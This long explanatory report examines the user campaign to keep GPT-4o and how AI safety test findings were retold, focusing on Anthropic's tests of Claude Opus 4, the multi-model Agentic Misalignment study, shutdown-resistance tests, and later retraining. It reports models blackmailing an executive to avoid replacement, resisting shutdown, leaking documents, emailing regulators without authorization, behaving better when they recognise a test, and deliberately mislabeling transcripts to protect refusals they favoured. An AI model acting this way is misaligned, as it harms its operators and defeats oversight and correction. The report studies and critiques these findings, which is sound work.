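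The practical complaints came from people who had built their work around the model's behavior. One described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others objected to losing the choice of model, especially since they were paying. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Users attached to GPT-4o wrote about it as a particular individual. Some had given it a name, and one explained that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". For such a user, switching to another model meant losing the companion. Others credited GPT-4o with easing their anxiety or depression, or wrote that they were grieving.

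Lai also tested whether the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", the share was 51.6%, but there were only 31 of these. The language of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that the removal of choice was a "key catalyst", but the data can't establish that. People who tend to write that a company "forced" something on them may also tend to write about their rights, whatever first made them angry.

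Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them using categories that Wu had defined. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count toward two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
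| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but it appeared in fewer than half of the posts that gave one. Among posts that made a demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% included a request for access to GPT-4o. About a fifth contained objections to how OpenAI had changed the model's behavior, for example by rerouting conversations. Only 1% contained requests for compensation or similar redress.

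These percentages are provisional. Wu had checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, where a human researcher's agreement with a panel of AI models ranged from moderate to good, and had not yet checked the coding of demands. Both studies also sampled people posting under #Keep4o, who had already decided that they wanted the model kept. The samples can therefore show why campaigners cared, but not how many ChatGPT users agreed with them. A few people also wrote a great deal, and the accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten original posts each.

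### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many campaigners claimed that OpenAI's newer models were cold and had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this in March 2026. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten user messages, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers ran every conversation five times each with GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model of the GPT-5 generation, which produced 2,100 replies in total. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

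The models' empathy scores hardly differed. GPT-4o averaged 8.73, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, and differences that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.115). But scores for recognizing that a user was in danger rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for avoiding harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

The gaps between the models were much larger at particular moments than on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored only 7.64 for the safety of its advice, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy.

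The study gives good reason to doubt that GPT-4o was safer for vulnerable people, but it does not refute the campaigners. It did not test GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-4o for most of them. It also used the API, where the version of GPT-4o may have differed from the one in ChatGPT. The researchers instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference that users noticed. Average scores were close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to stand out.

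No one has independently checked the scoring. Keeman and Keeman did not compare any of the scores with human ratings, and one of them founded the company that makes the scoring tool. They attribute the users' impression to GPT-4o being less consistent and so producing more memorable high points. That is speculative, since its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's.

Even if users were wrong about empathy, they could have been right about tone. OpenAI acknowledged in August that GPT-5 had come across as too reserved. A scripted conversation with a stranger also cannot measure what someone loses when a model they have talked to for a year is withdrawn.

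### Did OpenAI give in to attachment or correct an unfair decision?

Some see the restoration as OpenAI yielding to an attachment that its own product had created. The week before GPT-5's launch, the company acknowledged cases where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a post quoted by Willison. It then made the model available again to paying users. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", according to Wu. On this view, the strength of users' feeling was a warning sign, and their praise was weak evidence that the model was good for them, because people usually defend a product they depend on.

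Others think paying customers had a fair complaint about the abrupt removal. They had subscribed to a service that offered several models, and OpenAI withdrew most of them overnight. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that customer support had confirmed in June that no existing models would disappear when GPT-5 arrived. This is one customer's account, but Altman effectively admitted that the first removal had been too sudden when he later promised notice.

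The two views are compatible, since someone who thought GPT-4o harmful could still have objected to what OpenAI did on August 7. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarizes, thought that ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but that losing this help without warning could hurt people who relied on it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. If that is right, emotional dependence was a reason to withdraw the model gradually.

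Users had two weeks' notice and a set of warmth controls before the second retirement, yet Wu found more posts around February 13 than at any other time in the eight months. Two weeks was short, and the campaign had had half a year to organize, which may explain part of the peak. Still, the reaction suggests that many supporters minded losing this particular model more than the lack of warning.

OpenAI's conduct fits the fair-complaint view somewhat better. In August it restored access to GPT-4o and promised notice before any removal, but never promised to keep the model permanently, and Altman said from the start that usage would determine how long it stayed. In February the company did not give in to a larger campaign. Commercial interest would also explain this pattern, because the August complaints came from subscribers in the middle of a difficult launch, whereas by February few people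 were still using the model.

### Complaints in opposite directions

In August, users campaigned to bring back a version of GPT-4o closely related to the flattering update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. A company guided only by the number of complaints would have moved away from this personality in spring and back toward it in summer.

The two groups may have consisted largely of different people. Neither Lai nor Wu followed users from one episode to the other. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so it can easily have one large group that finds a personality unbearable and another that depends on it, and either group can fill a social network with posts for a week.

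The April screenshots showed specific replies, such as praise for an absurd business plan, that anyone could recognize as bad. The August posts showed that people valued GPT-4o, but not whether it was good for them. Answering that would have required evidence about its effects, such as how well it responded to someone in crisis.

OpenAI eventually responded by letting users set the chatbot's tone. This works well for differences in taste, since people who dislike warmth can turn it down. It helps less with users who are becoming dependent on the chatbot, because they may be the most likely to choose a warmer tone.

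## How do test findings change when they are retold?

The disputes over GPT-4o began with its users, but other widely retold claims about AI models begin with tests that a developer runs and writes up itself. Readers can compare each retelling of these claims with the developer's report to see what is missing.

The two best-known cases come from tests of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Two of four early news stories about the first case, the blackmail test, included its main conditions, but none of the four headlines did. In the second case, about whistleblowing, an Anthropic researcher was the first to leave out the conditions, in a post about the test.

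### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, released with the model on May 22, 2025, is more than 120 pages long, and its description of the blackmail test takes up less than a page. The researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to planted emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

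Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To draw out blackmail, the researchers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. It did so more often when the emails implied different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for that version. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail, at lower rates. The passage does not give the number of runs or the text of the emails.

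Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit". This is compatible with the 84% figure, because that figure covers only runs of one scenario, which left the model a single alternative, while "rare" refers to everything Anthropic tried. Anthropic added that the behavior did not seem to reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts. It also acknowledged that such actions were more common than in earlier models, so quoting only the word "rare" also leaves out part of the finding.

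### What each account kept

Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* story the next day kept nearly all of this, including the pretend company, the emails, the instruction in the prompt and the two remaining options, and replaced the 84% with "most". But its headline, "Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down", reads like a report about a real engineer.

TechCrunch's headline also left out qualifications that its story included. The headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". In the story, much of which the blogger Mowshowitz reproduced in *Claude 4 You*, the reporter Maxwell Zeff gave the 84% blackmail rate together with its condition and explained that Anthropic had made blackmail the last resort in the test.

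Other stories had already left out important conditions in the body. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* describes the emails as fictional but omits the instruction in the prompt and the lack of alternatives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* gives the 84% figure and describes a test, but leaves out the same two facts. Readers therefore cannot tell that the researchers had to rule out the model's preferred course before it turned to blackmail.

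Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, summarized the assessment in a widely quoted X thread, writing that "you can put it in situations where it will attempt to use blackmail". This is accurate and conveys that someone has to create the situation, but it doesn't describe what the situation was. Aengus Lynch, an outside researcher then working with Anthropic on a follow-up study, posted that blackmail occurred "across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given", without mentioning any test setup.

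| Account | Fictional setting | Instruction in the prompt | Lack of alternatives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card by Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84%, with its condition |
| Story by Nolan in Fortune | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Most" |
| Story by Zeff in TechCrunch | Yes | Yes | "Last resort" | 84%, with its condition |
| Story in Axios | Yes | No | No | "On multiple occasions" |
| Story in The Decoder | Yes | No | No | 84%, with its condition |
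| Bowman's post | Implied | No | No | None |
| The four headlines | No | No | No | None |

Two of the stories also added a sequence of events that is not in the system card. Axios reported that the model "did start with less drastic efforts", and Zeff wrote that it tried more ethical means before resorting to blackmail. Readers would picture a model that pleads, fails and then escalates. The system card describes a model that generally preferred to plead and a scenario that made pleading useless.

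Axios also wrote that Claude Opus 4 could "conceal intentions". This does not fit the blackmail finding, since Anthropic reported that the final model nearly always described its extreme actions openly. The claim probably comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version and found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. The opening of the Axios story combined the two findings, though the story mentioned further down that Apollo had tested an early version.

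### The whistleblowing post

Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 could lock users out of systems or email journalists and law enforcement when the users were involved in egregious wrongdoing. It did so frequently in scenarios where it also had access to a command line and the system prompt contained a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly".

In the published example, the model worked for a simulated drug company and discovered that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. It emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, with copies to the financial regulator and the news organization ProPublica. Its prompt had told it to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. Anthropic called this prompt "moderately leading" and saw similar,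 somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts. The Decoder described the prompts as "vague" and wrote that the model acted "without being told to".

The system card also contains a count that the widely shared posts left out. Anthropic ran a classifier over 414 test conversations per model to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, or 14%, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was released on the same day as Opus 4. So the behavior was not new, although Claude Opus 4's actions were often more extreme. The 14% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, because another AI model conducted the conversations, following instructions that Anthropic had largely written to provoke trouble. The classifier also counted bold actions other than whistleblowing.

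Bowman described the finding in two consecutive posts, which Mowshowitz reproduced. In the first, he warned readers to be careful about telling the model to "be bold" or "take initiative" when it had access to real tools. In the second, which began "If it thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral", he wrote that the model would contact the press and regulators and try to lock "you" out of the relevant systems. Anyone who quoted only the second post left out the instruction in the prompt and the fact that the company was simulated, and the word "you" made it sound as if the reader were the one suspected of wrongdoing.

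Austen Allred replied by asking whether Anthropic's team had lost their minds, and his post drew 1.1 million views before he deleted it. Bowman rewrote his own post to mention the prompting style and the unlimited access to tools, then deleted it because people were taking it out of context. Another user announced the deletion as breaking news and repeated the original claim without its conditions. That post reached 1.2 million views, so the deletion drew more attention to the claim. View counts measure how often X displayed the posts, not how many people believed them.

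Many readers thought the behavior was a feature Anthropic had built on purpose. One wrote that he would stop using Claude because he would not risk it "calling the authorities on me". Others assumed that only Claude did this. Theo, a software developer who posts under his first name, reported getting the same behavior from OpenAI's o4-mini in 15 minutes, and he then got it from xAI's Grok 3 mini.

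Bowman's correction also departed from the original finding, this time by making it sound more reassuring. In his rewritten post, he called the prompting "unusual but not super exotic". When he later deleted the post, he wrote that the behavior was "not possible in normal usage" and required "very unusual instructions". The system card advises users to be cautious with such instructions because the model might misfire on incomplete or misleading information. This advice implies that the behavior could occur outside a laboratory.

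Even a careful summary may mislead. Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, posted that Claude Opus 4 "sometimes" tried to email regulators and the media when it discovered simulated fraud, and he quoted the relevant passage. Mowshowitz thought the post was correct, but that people reading it quickly would still expect the behavior to happen far more often, and with far less provocation, than it does.

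### The June 2025 study of 16 models

In June, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a larger study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The company uses the term for an AI agent that works against its employer to preserve itself or achieve a goal. The researchers again placed each model in a simulated company with access to its email. In the main scenario, the model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. and that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair.

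Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls 79% the lowest rate. But VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* includes a chart of rates from 65% to 96%, so 79% is the lowest only among the five models that both articles name. Claude Opus 4's rate was higher than its 84% in May, but the researchers had changed the scenario, so the increase doesn't mean that the model had become more dangerous in a month.

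The study's most important addition was to show that competing companies' models behaved much as Claude did. The May finding had encouraged the belief that something was wrong with Anthropic's training in particular, and the new results made that explanation much less likely.

The researchers also varied the conditions, which can help show what drives the behavior. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have the same goals, so a goal conflict was not necessary. Models also misbehaved without a threat of replacement. In a separate scenario at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when the company's new direction conflicted with their goals, though nobody planned to replace them. Direct orders, such as not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced the rate of blackmail from 96% to 37%. These comparisons support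 the idea that either a threat or a goal conflict can be enough to cause misconduct, but only within scenarios that researchers had built to produce it.

When researchers asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as tests. VentureBeat presents this as a worrying sign about real deployments. The difference is some evidence against the objection that the models were only playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers did not assign these classifications at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. If the figures are for Claude Opus 4, both are far below its 96% blackmail rate, which suggests that asking the question, or some other change in the setup, lowered the rate considerably.

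In a passage quoted by Nolan, Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm." They added that real deployments usually offer more nuanced alternatives, so a model would be more likely to raise its concerns or find another way. At the time, they had not observed this kind of misconduct in any real deployment. Lynch told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely prevented the AI systems then in use from taking such actions.

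The study also included a scenario in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Most models canceled the alert in at least some runs. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and considered it even less likely than the blackmail scenario. VentureBeat repeated the word "contrived" but concluded that current AI systems lack "fundamental ethical boundaries" when something threatens their existence or goals, a much broader claim than one artificial scenario can support.

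### Five recurring changes

Most of the errors in these retellings come from the same few changes. One is a *lost denominator*, where the retelling keeps a percentage but omits what it is a percentage of. In Zeff's story, engineers faced a blackmail attempt "84% of the time" if the new system shared Claude's values. The figure is right, but someone who reads only that sentence will think it refers to engineers who replace AI models rather than to runs in a single test.

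In a *lost setup*, the retelling leaves out what the researchers did to produce the result. In a much-repeated story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. *Lessons from a Chimp* points out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The full prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many other hints the model received.

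*"Can" becomes "does"* when a retelling presents a result that researchers were able to produce as the model's habit. Bowman made this change within his own thread, going from "you can get" to "it will." Headlines encourage it because they normally use the present tense, so "turns to blackmail" could describe either the outcome of a set of runs or something that happens regularly.

Other retellings present a test as a real event. The Decoder's headline says the model blackmailed an engineer, although no such engineer existed. Such retellings can also affect the data people use to track harm from AI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI incident monitor with an entry titled *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025). The AI-written summary mentions "controlled tests" but classifies them as an incident or hazard. Someone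 who only counts entries would count these tests alongside accidents and misuse. The monitor carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

Finally, retellings *attribute human motives to the model*. Fortune's headline attributes the blackmail to a wish "to avoid being shut down", and The Decoder wrote that the model showed "a mind of its own". A single run seldom establishes a model's motive. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced the behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro to confusion about which instruction took priority, and the behavior stopped once the prompt gave priority to shutdown. In Palisade's own *Shutdown resistance in reasoning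 models*, clearer instructions reduced the behavior, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted, so the two teams disagree about whether unclear instructions fully explain the resistance.

### Do these changes affect readers, and where do they start?

Human-like wording may affect readers less than critics suppose. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read a set of articles. The researchers wrote two versions of each neutral text, one with human-like wording and one without. For example, one version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Among 718 readers of these texts, the wording made little or no difference to views on who is to blame for harm, whether AI will replace workers, whether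 safety tests work or how AI affects society.

Another 97 people read alarming articles instead, including an excerpt from Anthropic's account of the June blackmail study. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. The factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's impact on society. For confidence in testing it was only 37, and participants answered different questions before and after reading, which may explain some of the change.

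The experiment tested the three alarming articles together, so the effect of the blackmail story cannot be separated from the effects of the other two, which covered catastrophic risks and the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also did not compare a blackmail story that mentions the model's restricted options with one that omits them, and the neutral texts contained nothing like the claim that a model wanted to survive. Still, the results suggest that alarming content affects readers more than words like "think" do. If so, leaving out a test's setup probably does more harm than calling a model's output a decision.

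The best measurements of where exaggeration starts come from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared peer-reviewed papers with 462 press releases that leading British universities issued about them in 2011 and 668 news stories about the same studies. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice to readers than the paper gave, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells.

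| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news with it, if the press release had it | Share of news with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

On at least two of these measures, more than a third of press releases had already gone beyond the paper, and journalists mostly passed the exaggeration on. Exaggerating also seemed to gain the universities little. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated press releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The few press releases with caveats showed no sign of getting less coverage, and news stories were more likely to include a caveat if the press release had one. Because the study was observational, it cannot prove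 that the wording of press releases caused the wording of the news. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, later found fewer causal overstatements in press releases, which suggests that the practice can change.

Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for AI test findings. The two Claude cases fit the pattern reasonably well. Anthropic published caveats next to the blackmail result, and at least some reporters repeated them. In the other case, an Anthropic researcher left the caveats out of a post, and so did the people who shared it. But the health study concerned national news, while a post on X can reach a million people without any journalist reading the original. AI companies also publish most of these findings themselves, often without a peer-reviewed paper to compare the retellings against.

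### Does the exaggeration begin in the research?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), written by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, partly blames the way researchers describe their results in studies of AI "scheming". It quotes Anthropic's June study, in which models appear "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". The same study describes the models as having "calculated it as the optimal path", a phrase quoted in Fortune, so journalists who attributed motives to Claude could draw on the study's own wording.

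They compare a language model to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. The performance shows that the actor can produce such behavior, but not how the actor behaves off stage. The blackmail study's published supplementary material, they note, acknowledges that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and blocked other ways of reaching its goal. The study therefore shows that models can generate unethical behavior, but it shows "relatively little" about their propensity to do so.

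They also suspect that the alarm often comes from the story around a test. If a model is instructed to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is better, and alternates between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity. But if the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, the same wavering looks like resistance to human control. Running both versions would show how much of the result depends on the menacing details. Without this comparison, a result may show only that models struggle with contradictory instructions.

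The main reply is that a single example can be worth reporting even if it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. One of the research teams criticized in *Lessons from a Chimp* presented its finding as an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about likelihood. If people believe training has made a behavior impossible, one clear case proves them wrong. Lynch told VentureBeat that the blackmail results surprised him because developers train all leading models not to cause harm. The findings are also useful because a company that knows about the behavior can limit what its AI agents may access and have a person approve irreversible actions.

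*Lessons from a Chimp* accepts that anecdotes can reveal risks and that early publication is sometimes justified when models change every few months. But it argues that a single bad act may be an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only repeated observation can show which. It also argues that great danger does not justify accepting weaker evidence, because results that later fail to hold up would discredit the whole field.

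This objection does not refute the blackmail finding, because an 84% rate is too high to be an accident and models from several companies behaved similarly. The objection is much stronger against claims about why models behave this way or how often they do. A few transcripts are enough to show that a behavior is possible, and a percentage is useful mainly for comparing models on the same test.

Some readers made the opposite mistake and dismissed the result altogether. One argued on X that the blackmail test undermined the case for worrying about AI because researchers had goaded the model into a role-playing exercise. The test restricted the model's options, which limits what it can show about ordinary use. But Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4 to be harmless, and that training still failed in most runs under enough pressure.

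## How did AI companies respond to retold test findings?

Anthropic responded to the uproar over Claude Opus 4 within hours by explaining its tests. About five months later, it began releasing models that never attempted blackmail in those tests. The company's own testing probably did more than the headlines to prompt this retraining, since Anthropic had found and published the behavior itself. The responses of OpenAI, Google and xAI are harder to trace, partly because much of the criticism went to Anthropic, which had disclosed the problem.

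### Anthropic's first replies

In May 2025, Anthropic mostly clarified what it had already published. Bowman rewrote and then deleted his post about whistleblowing, and a spokesperson answered VentureBeat's questions by pointing to the system card. VentureBeat had first called the behavior a "feature" but corrected this because Anthropic had not designed it.

Some critics raised a valid concern that no clarification could resolve. A developer who posts as Teknium noted that language models often mistake harmless requests, such as one for a spicy mayo recipe, for dangerous ones. A model that acts on its suspicions could therefore report innocent people. The system card had already warned of this risk.

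Anthropic did not retract the findings. The changelog for July and September in a later version of the card (Anthropic, 2025) lists a new footnote, formatting fixes and corrected numbers for a coding test, but no change to the blackmail or whistleblowing results.

### A policy on models that report wrongdoing

In the system card, Anthropic had called whistleblowing by a model "perhaps appropriate in principle" but risky in practice. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and which the company uses in training, keeps this distinction. For now, Claude should basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because its judgment is not good enough and society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude should instead raise concerns or decline to continue, according to passages quoted in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch,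 Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec similarly forbids models to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI argues more generally that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Lynch and colleagues point out that Google has published no comparable specification for Gemini.

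The case that the outcry caused Anthropic's rule is weak, because the rule came eight months after the outcry and follows from a position the company had already taken before it. The outcry may still have shown Anthropic that customers wanted a clear rule.

The rule is also hard to apply. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as Atlas, an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a false safety claim. It raised this with company leaders and agreed to drop the issue when they told it to. After the model's launch, a key employee resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas then tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, Atlas gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted the question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

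Lynch and colleagues consider the constitution ambiguous here. It lists hiding material risks from the public among illegitimate uses of power, but it also warns Claude against drastic action on its own initiative. The models rarely sent confidential information outside the company, doing so in 9 of 260 runs (20 for each of 13 models). Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models once each, and the remaining six never. The counts exclude coaching an employee, which the researchers could not reliably score by machine.

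### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic explained the blackmail a year after reporting it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published on May 8, gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is a shorter version for the public.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behavior came from a gap in safety training, rather than from safety training that accidentally rewarded it or from training for other skills. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test gave the model control of an email account. The researchers think that Claude, in a situation its safety training had not covered, relied on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acting as AI characters in such stories often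 do.

Several experiments support this account. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped a character called Claude more than the underlying model. Training a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction about well-behaved AI reduced misbehavior, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. More of the usual safety training slightly lowered the rate in a smaller model, which is evidence against the idea that this training had been encouraging blackmail.

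The evidence is stronger for the gap in safety training than for the role of science fiction. Stories about good AI can reduce blackmail even if stories about bad AI did not cause it. Testing this directly would require removing the hostile stories from the original training text and retraining the model, which would be very expensive. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

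Anthropic changed the emphasis when it summarized the work on X. In posts quoted in Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said the behavior originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" and that its own later training had made the behavior neither worse nor better. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) mentioned only the fiction and left out Anthropic's responsibility for not covering agents that use tools in its safety training.

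### Which training changes worked

Anthropic first tried training Claude on situations like those in the test. The researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI had behaved well. Its average rate of misbehavior across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

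The results were much better when the training examples included reasons. When generating new examples, the researchers instructed the model to think about its ethical obligations, then removed the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

The most efficient method used quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself has no opportunity to misbehave.

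| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehavior in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues imply the last figure but do not state it. They report a rate of 19%, which they describe as 19 times higher, for a version in which Claude did not rewrite its answers to fit the constitution. After the advice training, one model reasoned that an AI willing to blackmail its operators is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down".

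In a separate experiment, combining documents about the constitution with positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was different, so this result can't be ranked with the others. Adding tools to safety exercises also helped a little, even though the model never needed to use them.

The Next Web (2026) described the new training data as stories in which AI characters are cornered in the same kinds of ways and choose differently. But Kutasov and colleagues stress that their stories did not target such situations. The difference matters because training on near-copies of a test may teach a model only that test, so a model that improves after training on unrelated material has probably changed more generally.

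### What a perfect score shows

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never attempted blackmail in the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 attempted it in up to 96% of runs. This is good evidence that newer models behave differently in that scenario. Palat went further and wrote that Anthropic claims to have "fully removed" the misalignment, which a score on one set of tests cannot establish.

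Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than later models' scores because Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 is the only other released model trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the measured rate of blackmail without improving the model's results on a broader assessment. They call it risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test.

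A model may also do well because it recognizes the test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. Publicity can make this problem worse. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose original training predated the 2025 study's publication, so that training could not have included coverage of the study. Later models' training data may include many articles about the fictional executive and his affair.

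If a model never attempts blackmail in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 runs, the limit would be about 0.3%. Both limits apply only to the scenario tested.

Newer Claude models did misbehave in other scenarios. Lynch and colleagues had models grade transcripts in which another AI refused its operator's instructions, making "non-compliant" the correct label. They told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts, apparently to protect refusals it thought were right. When they told it instead that developers would use transcripts labeled "compliant" for this training, its error rate fell to 3.3%.

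The researchers had searched for transcripts likely to provoke this reaction, and stricter grading instructions greatly reduced the errors. But the model had still worked against the people giving it instructions, which is the general problem the blackmail test was meant to reveal. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

### Did publicity cause the retraining?

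The retraining came after the headlines, so publicity could have influenced it. But in its documents, Anthropic credits its own testing. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training, and Kutasov and colleagues write that the results made the need for better safety training clear. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic could have left out the effect of bad press.

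The same assessment also found that the models were more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Kutasov and colleagues list these less famous faults alongside the blackmail as reasons for changing the training, which suggests that Anthropic did not act only on what had gone viral. The company also had a commercial reason to act, since businesses are unlikely to give an AI agent access to their email if they expect it to misuse what it finds.

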